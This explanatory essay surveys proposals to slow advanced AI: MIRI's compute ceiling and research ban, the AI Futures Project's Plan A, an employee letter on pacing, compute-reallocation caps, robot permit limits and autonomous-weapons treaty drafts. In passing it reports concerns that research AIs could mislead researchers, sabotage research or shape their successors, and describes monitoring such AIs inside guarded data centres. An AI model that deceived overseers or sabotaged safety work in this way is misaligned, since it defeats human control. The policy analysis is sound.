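MIRI also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. It uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, by the time the agreement took effect, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what required between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it was drafted. MIRI thought the recent trend was even faster.

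MIRI admits that if the ceiling is lower than necessary, the world gives up a great deal of useful AI. A low ceiling is also harder to enforce, because small runs are harder to spot than big ones, and MIRI doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters of only 16 H100s. The numbers are a first guess, and the coalition could change them. It could also exempt particular work, such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology.

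Compute limits would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms can do the same job with fewer chips. If the threefold annual trend continued, a cluster as dangerous as 16 H100s are today would need about five H100s after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of one after four, which is within the range of a consumer PC. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They say such a ban would normally be a bad idea, and they expect it to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people.

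The draft agreement lets everyone keep using models that predate it, however large. This exemption was fairly safe if the models of November 2025 were harmless, but it gets less safe with each new generation. Scher and colleagues say that if a model that could cause a catastrophe already exists, governments will also have to control how people run it, which would be far more intrusive. This is their main reason for not waiting.

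Others have proposed ceilings with the same structure. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision is a global compute ceiling. The treaty would also commit governments to testing emergency plans and negotiating the creation of an agency to enforce the ceiling. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher ceiling in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would limit training to 10^27 FLOP and running speed to 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

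Aguirre's training ceiling is a thousand times MIRI's and twice the size of the Grok 4 run. Under Aguirre's ceiling, companies could continue roughly as they are but would soon have to stop, whereas MIRI's would set them back several years. The industry would accept the higher ceiling much more readily. But that ceiling relies on a guess that no training run between the present frontier and 10^27 operations would be dangerous. And if efficiency triples each year, a run of that size would, after two years, achieve what would take nine times as much computation today.

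### Plan A: a slower climb

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, shares MIRI's fear of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion but wants AI development to continue under joint control. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a year-by-year scenario of how that might go. The group calls the scenario Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when companies would otherwise have built it, to 2040.

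The two governments begin by declaring where their chips are. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all chips into data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. All training of new models then stops while negotiators work out permanent rules, but customers can still use existing models. When training resumes, the companies have to publish their research, including their algorithms, though they keep the weights of frontier models secret.

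From then on the two governments raise a ceiling on capabilities together. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the timetable in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Companies advance quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the mid-2030s at AIs about as able as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work inside guarded data centres on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Nobody goes further until that work succeeds. According to the scenario, China might accept such a deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

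Plan A also sets quotas, but they are generous. The scenario caps growth in computing and robot production at fourfold a year and makes companies buy permits for their share. By 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents, more than 6,500 times the capacity of the largest AI data centre in May 2026. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo spoke of tradable compute permits that allow one doubling a year. Over five years, that would permit a 32-fold increase, compared with 1,024-fold under a fourfold annual limit.

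The quotas would initially exempt gaming PCs and other consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the planners would act if production of consumer chips looked likely to roughly double from its present level. Governments could then extend the permits to those chips or have manufacturers redesign them to be useless for training AI.

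### Would a complete halt last?

Plan A calls the alternative, stopping outright, "Plan S", and treats MIRI's agreement as the leading version of it. It says Plan S would be the better choice if the treaty were stable and if more capable AIs did little to help with safety. But it predicts that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

The record of arms control suggests that a halt may not last. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before New START expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran collapsed much sooner. If countries do nothing during a halt and it then fails, they will face the same problem as before, perhaps in a worse political climate.

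They also worry about chips that inspectors never find. Alexander reports an estimate that a search could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% for a secret project. In a country with 10 million H100-equivalents, 150,000 would stay hidden. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach MIRI's ceiling in under five hours and 10^26 FLOP in 19 days. The Plan A team calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off its own intelligence explosion, so the official projects should have solved alignment by then. Ordinary technical progress sets a third time limit, because neither side can trust the other's declarations once a dangerous model needs only the hardware of a university department.

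Scher and colleagues had already dealt with much of this in MIRI's draft, published eight months before Plan A. They thanked Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both co-wrote Plan A, for comments. They argue that the absolute number of hidden chips is what matters, because an undeclared cluster that can train a superintelligence is no safer when the declared data centres have grown a hundred times larger. A defender of Plan A could answer that the declared AIs would also be far more capable by then and could help to catch or contain a secret project.

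The deepest disagreement is over using AI to solve alignment. Plan A depends on it. Scher and colleagues accept that it might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs good enough to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. The AIs may also be misaligned, in which case researchers would have to get trustworthy work from systems disposed to mislead them. To guard against this, Plan A would confine the AIs to data centres, where people and other companies' AIs would monitor them. MIRI does not think anyone could justifiably be confident in these safeguards.

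MIRI and Plan A also disagree about research. MIRI would forbid the most important work on algorithms because every efficiency gain makes small clusters more dangerous. Plan A would have companies publish that work so that outsiders can look for safety problems and for biases that a company or government has trained into a model. Publishing discoveries would also reduce the incentive to race, since competitors would get them too, but it would give them to anyone with hidden chips as well.

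MIRI intends its proposed halt to end eventually. The conditions for ending it include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, a consensus that the field's methods work, and a single, internationally monitored project to take AI further. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might be enough, but leaders can more easily shorten a long halt than extend a short one that turns out to be inadequate.

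The treaty record is less discouraging for MIRI than the Plan A team suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of MIRI's models, came into force in 1970 and still has nearly every country as a member. But it failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft treaty has to do better, because MIRI assumes that a single superintelligence is enough to cause catastrophe.

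A fragile deal is a problem for Plan A as well. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the plan would increase the stock of compute roughly a hundredfold by 2033 while holding software back. If the deal broke down, the resulting intelligence explosion would be much faster than the one the plan had prevented. To guard against this, Plan A includes an arrangement to destroy the data centres if the deal ends. If treaties rarely last, there should be few chips in the world when this one fails, which is a strong argument for keeping Plan A's capability rules and making its compute quotas much tighter.

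Kokotajlo estimated a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The US government could impose a quota on how American companies use their own compute without China's consent, which Plan A and MIRI's agreement both require. In the summer of 2026, many employees of those companies asked for measures along these lines.

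On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means moderating when more capable AI is developed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. The software developer Simon Willison reported that there were 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

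The letter asked for less than its name suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that it calls for preparing the means to slow down, not for slowing down now. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. Still, the signatories were building these systems themselves, and they worried about what would happen once AI did most AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they acknowledged no company could realistically slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with the White House the need to pace development.

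In September, the lead sponsors of the three strongest state AI laws went further and told the companies, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), to set up a joint pacing framework immediately and not wait for the federal government.

### Four ways to slow American companies

A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project offered four concrete options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues admit that they worked these out in less than a week. They would begin with the simplest, then move to either the second or the third, which are better but harder.

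The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers.

The second would require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to two uses, for example at least 70% to customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results, with a few exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would bear the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. Lifland and colleagues would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do no harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules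 worked.

Requiring these shares would be a drastic change. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A 70% minimum would more than double that share. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and other uses, so it would have to change less.

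The third option would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the moment when an AI used for research is capable enough to sabotage it or to shape its successor to suit itself. The public would also get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. The rule would have little effect if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming would give up little by agreeing to it.

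The fourth is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below, say, 1% a month. Three companies at 1% a month each would reach a combined risk of about 40% in 17 months. Lifland and colleagues chose this limit because their illustrative figure for the risk from development at full speed is 75%, and they think 40% might be about as low as the United States could get alone while staying ahead of China. They contrast it with the American aviation standard, which allows a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours.

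They consider the risk ceiling the best of the four if assessors apply it well. It rewards a company for using a safer but less efficient design, and it slows development most when the danger is greatest. Most of the time gained from fixed compute shares comes early, when the models are less capable and extra time is less useful. But a risk estimate is a matter of opinion, so it is as open to lobbying and favouritism as a licence, whereas a 70% rule is the same for everyone.

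How long such limits could last depends on China. Lifland and colleagues estimate that America leads by four to eight months, but think China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models. Scher and colleagues had estimated that a unilateral American pause would gain around six months.

AI developers can get computing power for safety research by taking it from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in an economic model. Taking compute from capabilities research delays every later advance, including those that customers want, while taking it from customers doesn't change when advances arrive. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending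 on how risky development at full speed is assumed to be. Adding cuts to capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. This counts against making caps on research the main aim, but the result rests on an assumed relationship between safety compute and risk, which nobody has measured.

### Audited disclosures and a cap on research

By November the group had concentrated on one measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then move compute out of capabilities research.

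A company would log every job on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip and the hours used. It would convert the hours to a common unit and sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), on the plan's own website, suggest a disclosure every two weeks describing, for instance, 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as harmless. They give the following example of a company before and after pacing.

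| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first row includes customers' conversations that the company later uses for training. Larsen and Dean's main estimate is that a slightly stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They say this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to put something like Plan A or Plan S in place.

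A percentage cap allows more research compute as a company's total compute grows, which is one reason to expect only a temporary effect. Lowering research's share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, but if the company's total compute doubles every year, its researchers have as much as before in a little over two years. An absolute limit would avoid this problem, but it would fall hardest on the fastest-growing companies and be much harder to agree on.

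A formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a rough idea of the immediate effect. It makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, the cut from 66% to 15% would slow research to about half speed, since (15/66)^0.45 is about 0.51. The slowdown would be greater if much of the labour were AI running on the same capped chips. Tadepalli uses the model to dispute an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. After allowing for the growth in research compute, he puts AI's share below half, which strengthens the case for capping compute.

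A cap on research would also limit the build-up of unused methods, which a ceiling on training runs does not. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if governments delay only the training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods in the meantime. The first approved run would then produce a sudden jump in capability, and a rival could steal the unused methods before that. MIRI's ban on research addresses the same problem by much harsher means.

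Some researchers would rather delay the use of new models inside companies, as in the third August option. Lifland and Dean (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) compared caps with delays in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They found caps about as good or slightly better, but would ideally have both, because a cap slows research immediately while a delay does more in the long run. They thought the two were close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible.

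Either way, someone has to define capabilities research, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the safest definition would cover all of a company's work. They exempt customer service and narrow kinds of safety research and product development, and would count doubtful cases as capabilities. Some honest safety researchers' work would then count against the cap, which seems tolerable if the alternative is a cap that companies can evade by renaming their teams.

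The think tank IFP would make the scheme conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research posed severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would face incentives to move compute and staff into safety or customer applications only if it crossed a threshold. This avoids giving up useful progress unnecessarily, and it would be easier for a sceptical Congress to accept. Lifland and colleagues worry about waiting for such a trigger, because companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that AI can do a software engineer's whole job.

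## The case for limiting the number of robots

The limits described so far apply to chips or to what companies do with them, but Plan A would also ration robots. Without robots, even very capable AI can only do desk work, and people still have to build the power stations, data centres and chip factories. If AI could direct robots to do that work, a country's output would no longer depend on how many workers it has, and the industrial explosion that supporters of a limit fear could begin.

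### How fast robots could multiply

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out how this might happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect people to keep doing most physical work at first, with AI telling them how. Average workers would come closer to the output of the best ones (a gain of about 2×), firms would run better (3×), and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would take up manual work (2×). Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

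People can only work so fast, so further growth would have to come from replacing them. Davidson and Hadshar call this stage fully autonomous robot factories. Growth would then reinforce itself, because every new robot could help make more. They think this could be followed by a final stage, nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build almost anything. Small things are quicker to copy than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think days or weeks is a reasonable guess at the fastest possible doubling time for robots. The nanotechnology stage is by far the most speculative part of the argument, and the concern about robot factories does not depend on it.

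The number of robots in the world most recently took about six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly robots could double their own number. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. Some simplifications make this figure too short, but better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, so the final estimate is a year or less.

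The other asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of its own construction:

doubling time = cost of the robot ÷ yearly wage of the worker it replaces

The simplest version of this estimate gives about five months. Correcting for what it leaves out lengthens that to one to two years, and cheap AI labour in building the robots might then halve it. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, but it also gives about a year.

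Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used them to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and everything they made went into more machines. Output would double about every year, or in somewhat under two years allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months. No new technology is necessary. Today's economy can't grow this way because there aren't enough workers to staff the extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what it produces.

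Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in another two. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that takes the same approach, attributes the slow start to the industries that make machinery, which are a small part of the American economy and would have to grow first.

If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would have four times the production. It could use that production to make weapons, and would need few workers to build them or soldiers to use them. Binder also worries about concentration of power inside countries, and compares a state that no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers to one whose rulers live off oil. These are good reasons to want slower growth everywhere, but not for one country to limit its robots alone, since it would fall behind the others.

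### Plan A's permits

Plan A, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, makes the robot limit international. Participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors monitor it much as they monitor data centres. Under the limit of fourfold growth a year, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, about one for every four people. Companies want so many robots that a permit for one costs about $200,000.

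The permit would cost far more than the robot. Binder expects humanoid robots to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as they now make cars. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Adding a $200,000 permit would raise that to about 7,700 hours, or ten and a half months. Most businesses would gladly make that investment, so the price of a permit could well go higher.

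The government would give most of the money to citizens. If the cap of 80 million covers all robots in use, and their number has quadrupled in a year, 60 million of the permits are new. At $200,000 each, they would raise $12 trillion. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that the scenario's dividend starts at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032. That would cost about the same amount, and compute permits would bring in more.

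The cap on robots gives some protection to the limits on computing power. If the deal collapsed and governments destroyed the data centres, a country with a vast robot workforce could rebuild its chip factories quickly. The cap isn't meant to save jobs. Employment in the scenario falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, and the dividend replaces the lost wages.

The scenario applies the fourfold limit to the production of robots and compute. The figure of one doubling a year in Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview refers to economic growth, according to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The countries hold growth to about that rate by issuing permits for compute and robots. The two figures are compatible because robots and chips are only part of the economy. In the scenario, GDP grows by about 85% a year at this stage,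 while robot production can quadruple.

Kokotajlo also said that the cap is not one of Plan A's core principles. Someone could accept the rest of the plan but choose a different cap or none.

### When the cap would bind

Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how fast production had been growing since 2022. The last column shows annual growth, calculated from the paper's doubling times.

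| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4× |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3× |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 1.1× |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 1.2× |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 1.3× |

Humanoid production has been growing at exactly the rate the cap would allow, and production of every other kind of robot has grown far more slowly. Denain and Rivière don't expect the humanoid trend to be reliable. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

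Robot production would speed up if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. To see by how much, Denain and Rivière looked at what happened when wars created a sudden demand for complicated goods. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort began in earnest and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Soviet tank production went from 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold annual growth, and Western production of artillery shells for Ukraine went from almost no growth to 1.7-fold. Only two of the six cases exceeded fourfold growth: American tank production, at 4.5-fold a year, and synthetic rubber, at 4.7-fold. Even so, the rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Plan A's cap would not have restricted most of the wartime mobilisation.

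Robots also need factories. A Chinese company in a great hurry can build one in six to nine months, while a new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The workforce would be modest, with about 40,000 people to build the plants and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them.

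Gearboxes are the tightest bottleneck. An electric motor spins fast with little force, so each major joint of a robot needs a precision gearbox, called a reducer, to trade speed for force. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid design in the study uses six of them. Even if humanoids used the entire supply, production could not exceed 500,000 a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure. The supply of a second type, the cycloidal reducer, sets the same limit. If demand surged, reducer makers could increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, so fewer of them could be built.

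Denain and Rivière project production of about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. If demand surges then and growth is capped at fourfold a year, the cap would allow up to 12.8 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by then and could plausibly reach 5–10 million, but that anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. So the cap would probably make no difference before 2031.

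The cap might make no difference in 2032 either. Hamamoto reports that the countries in Plan A split robots and compute, with 35% going to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else. If that split applies to the 2032 figure, an American cap of 80 million implies a worldwide cap of about 230 million robots. If production reaches 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, the top of the plausible range, and then quadruples twice more, the world would have built about 115 million humanoids in total by the end of 2032, half the worldwide cap.

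The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. In Plan A very capable AIs are in charge, which could make permits scarce by 2032. But Binder's fully automated economy doubles only about once a year, and the cap permits two doublings. The cap would therefore limit growth in two situations. One is an early boom, when money and factories move in from other industries and a small robot industry grows much faster than the economy around it. The other comes later, if better technology makes robots much cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled between one and five times, which would take it from one doubling a year to the two that the cap permits.

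This means the cap guards against the fastest kinds of growth with little downside, but it only weakly addresses the fears that motivate it. If the number of American robots quadrupled every year, 80 million in 2032 would become 5.1 billion by 2035, about 15 for every person in the country. Anyone who thinks governments need time to adjust should probably want a much lower limit.

The cap would restrict drones even less. If production follows its recent trend until the end of 2027 and then quadruples every year, the world will be making 1.7 billion drones a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière think even 1 billion would be hard to reach, but 100–200 million looks achievable, partly because workshops can assemble drones without purpose-built factories. A fourfold cap would allow any of these production levels, so people worried about swarms of armed drones need a different kind of rule.

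### What counts as a robot

The five types in the table totalled about 50 million machines in 2025, of which 0.03% were humanoids. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners, which a permit scheme would have to exclude. But a cap on humanoids alone would encourage companies to build other kinds of robot instead. Binder expects the robotic workforce to be mostly factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and mobile bases with manipulators on top. VerWey's *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AI" to cover self-driving cars and "smart spaces" too.

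The research organisation RAND examined what might happen if human-level AI controlled agile, dexterous robots. It found no straightforward way to limit the risky combinations of abilities, so governments face a difficult trade-off between security and economic competitiveness.

A permit system could weight robots by how much work they can do, much as H100-equivalents put different chips on one scale, so a household robot vacuum would count for almost nothing. However, there is no agreed measure of a robot's capacity for work, and the same arm can do far more after a software update. The special economic zones may be more practical, because inspectors would look at whole factories and could ignore household robots.

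Regulators could also count reducers, since humanoids need so many. This would copy the approach to chips, but reducers are much easier to make. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need clean rooms. Engineers can also design robots to avoid using them, since some robots already do precise work with simple grippers. A limit on reducers might hold for a few years, but a limit on chips seems likely to hold for much longer.

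### Who would get the permits

With shares of 35% and 20%, the United States would have 80 million robots in 2032 and China about 46 million, although China has about four times as many people. Allocating robots by population would give China more than the United States. Allocating them by the number each country already has would reward whichever country built the most before the talks, so every country would have a reason to build quickly.

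China would also be accepting the smaller share in a field where it is strong and getting stronger. Japanese and European firms still hold about 85% of the market for traditional industrial robots, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics*, but China is more competitive in the cheaper, more flexible kinds that will probably make better use of AI. The Chinese company Unitree has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots.

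Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports the objection that China might accept equality with the United States but would refuse a deal that locked in American superiority. If that is right, he doubts both governments would sign any version in ordinary times. He also notes that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure to make them grew strong enough, and that the scenario includes some rebalancing of robot shares. Trade in permits would help a little, because China could buy more from countries with less use for them. But a government that regards robots as military power may not want to sell permits to a rival at any price.

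### Lost growth

Cheap robot labour could do enormous good. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If a cap on robots delays that growth, people will stay poor for longer, and some will die of things that money could have prevented.

Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and argued that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance. The scenario's figures support his first point, since an economy that grows by 85% a year becomes ten times larger in less than four years. The delay matters, but it is short compared with the decades that the same growth would take now.

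Others think the boom won't happen. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubts that there is a realistic path to 50% growth in a single year. A separate RAND economic model compares AI that replaces workers completely with AI that only assists them. In that model, full replacement adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If the sceptics are right, the number of robots would never reach the cap, and the policy would cost little beyond the inspectors' salaries. Supporters most want the cap if growth is explosive, which is also the only case in which it would be expensive.

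Binder raises a more serious objection to attempts to stop the explosion altogether. An automated economy could grow almost anywhere, and any country that allowed one would be vastly richer within a few years. Even if the United States and China both refused, they would have to stop everyone else, and he expects that "someone would say yes". A generous cap leaves less to gain by cheating than a ban does, but at a permit price of $200,000, a company would still save that much on each robot it hid.

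### Governments that want more robots

Governments are currently trying to get more robots. Japan, which is short of workers, has a target of 10 million by 2040. In 2021, under its 2021–2025 five-year plan, China set out to become a global leader in robotics by 2025, with the industry growing by more than 20% a year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Embodied Intelligence*. In 2023 it added a programme to spread robots through manufacturing, healthcare, logistics and education. The Communist Party's proposals for the current plan, which runs to 2030, list AI that works through robots among the industries of the future.

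All of these targets are far below Plan A's cap. An industry growing 20% a year takes almost four years to double, while the cap would allow two doublings in one year. Japan's target for 2040 is an eighth of the American allowance for 2032. A government could therefore accept the cap without reducing the number of robots it now plans to have.

Governments would find the conditions harder to accept than the limit itself. They would have to let foreign inspectors into their most advanced factories, confine AI-run industry to particular zones and charge their own manufacturers for something they now subsidise. All this would be easier to agree on while the industry is small and few companies have much to lose, but few politicians will see the need when the world makes only 16,000 humanoids a year.

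## The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

A robot cap like Plan A's would barely restrict drones, but most people who want rules on armed drones are asking for a treaty that forbids certain ways of choosing a target, not for a limit on numbers. The treaty would apply to any machine that chooses targets, however many an army owns.

### What the supporters want

Few supporters of a treaty want to ban every autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning only those that are unpredictable or that target people.

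The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. No country could develop or use an autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, so the ban would in effect extend to drones a rule that most countries already accept for mines.

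Weapons that attack objects could only target things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which remain military however they are used. An army may lawfully attack much else, but only because of how the enemy is using it at the time. A bus carrying soldiers stops being a lawful target when it goes back to carrying only civilians, which could happen between a weapon's launch and its strike.

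Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaigners, would also ban weapons that target people. It would judge other autonomous weapons by whether they allow "meaningful human control". According to the coalition's *Our policies*, a weapon fails this test if nobody can limit where or how long it operates, or if it could switch to a new type of target during a mission without a person's approval. Users would have to understand the weapon and the place well enough to predict what it will do there.

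Under either plan, a warship could keep its automatic guns for shooting down missiles. The Harpy, which dives on radars, would probably be allowed too, if its operators used it only briefly and in a small area without civilians. A quadcopter that searches a trench for human shapes would be illegal everywhere.

The table compares the two plans with the draft that a UN expert group considered in August 2026.

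| Type of weapon | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots | Expert group's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects the user cannot predict | Ban | Ban | Ban on use |
| Targets people | Ban | Ban, even with human control | No specific ban |
| Targets objects | Only objects that are military by nature, away from civilians, with limits on area and duration | Meaningful human control | Human judgement and control, realistic testing |

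Earlier drafts limited targets to objects that are military by nature, but the latest draft dropped this limit. The ICRC thought this omission and another seriously weakened the text. It still urged governments to start negotiating from the draft, presumably because the alternative was to start again.

### The moral argument

In a joint appeal in August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned of "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (quoted in The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policymakers from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, bases its objection on dignity. An autonomous weapon that targets people turns them into data for a machine to sort and attack. This wrongs soldiers as well as civilians, so better accuracy would not remove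 the objection.

The ICRC itself insists that a human always makes the decision to attack, by launching the weapon, so the common way of putting the dignity objection, "machines should not decide to kill", isn't quite right. The objection is that nobody chooses the particular person who dies. But a gunner who shells a wood doesn't know whom he will kill either, and it's hard to see how he respects his victims' dignity any better.

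Supporters can reply that the gunner at least has a reason to fire at that wood at that moment, while an autonomous weapon may kill anyone who fits a description, hours after it was activated, with nobody there to accept a surrender. The difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks if the weapon searches only a small area for a few minutes. The moral argument is hardest to defend if a machine proves better than soldiers at sparing civilians. The campaign would still ban such a machine if it targeted people, and some civilians might die as a result.

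### The legal argument

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and forbid attacks on anyone who is wounded, sick or surrendering. A soldier can check whether a target is lawful just before he fires. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand whether every strike it might make will be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. The ICRC thinks this is feasible when the target is a warship in open sea, but close to impossible when the targets are people, because a fighter can surrender after the launch.

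Lawyers have not settled what counts as one attack when a weapon can strike several times. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. Similarly, an existing protocol on mines applies several of its rules from the moment a soldier lays a mine. If the mission counted as a single attack, a commander might try to excuse one bad strike by pointing to the value of the others.

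The second part of the legal argument is that no one may be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* lists accountability among its main concerns. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If an autonomous drone kills a family, the commander can say that the weapon passed its tests, the manufacturer can say that the army used it in the wrong place, and the programmer can say that he wrote the code years earlier for another purpose.

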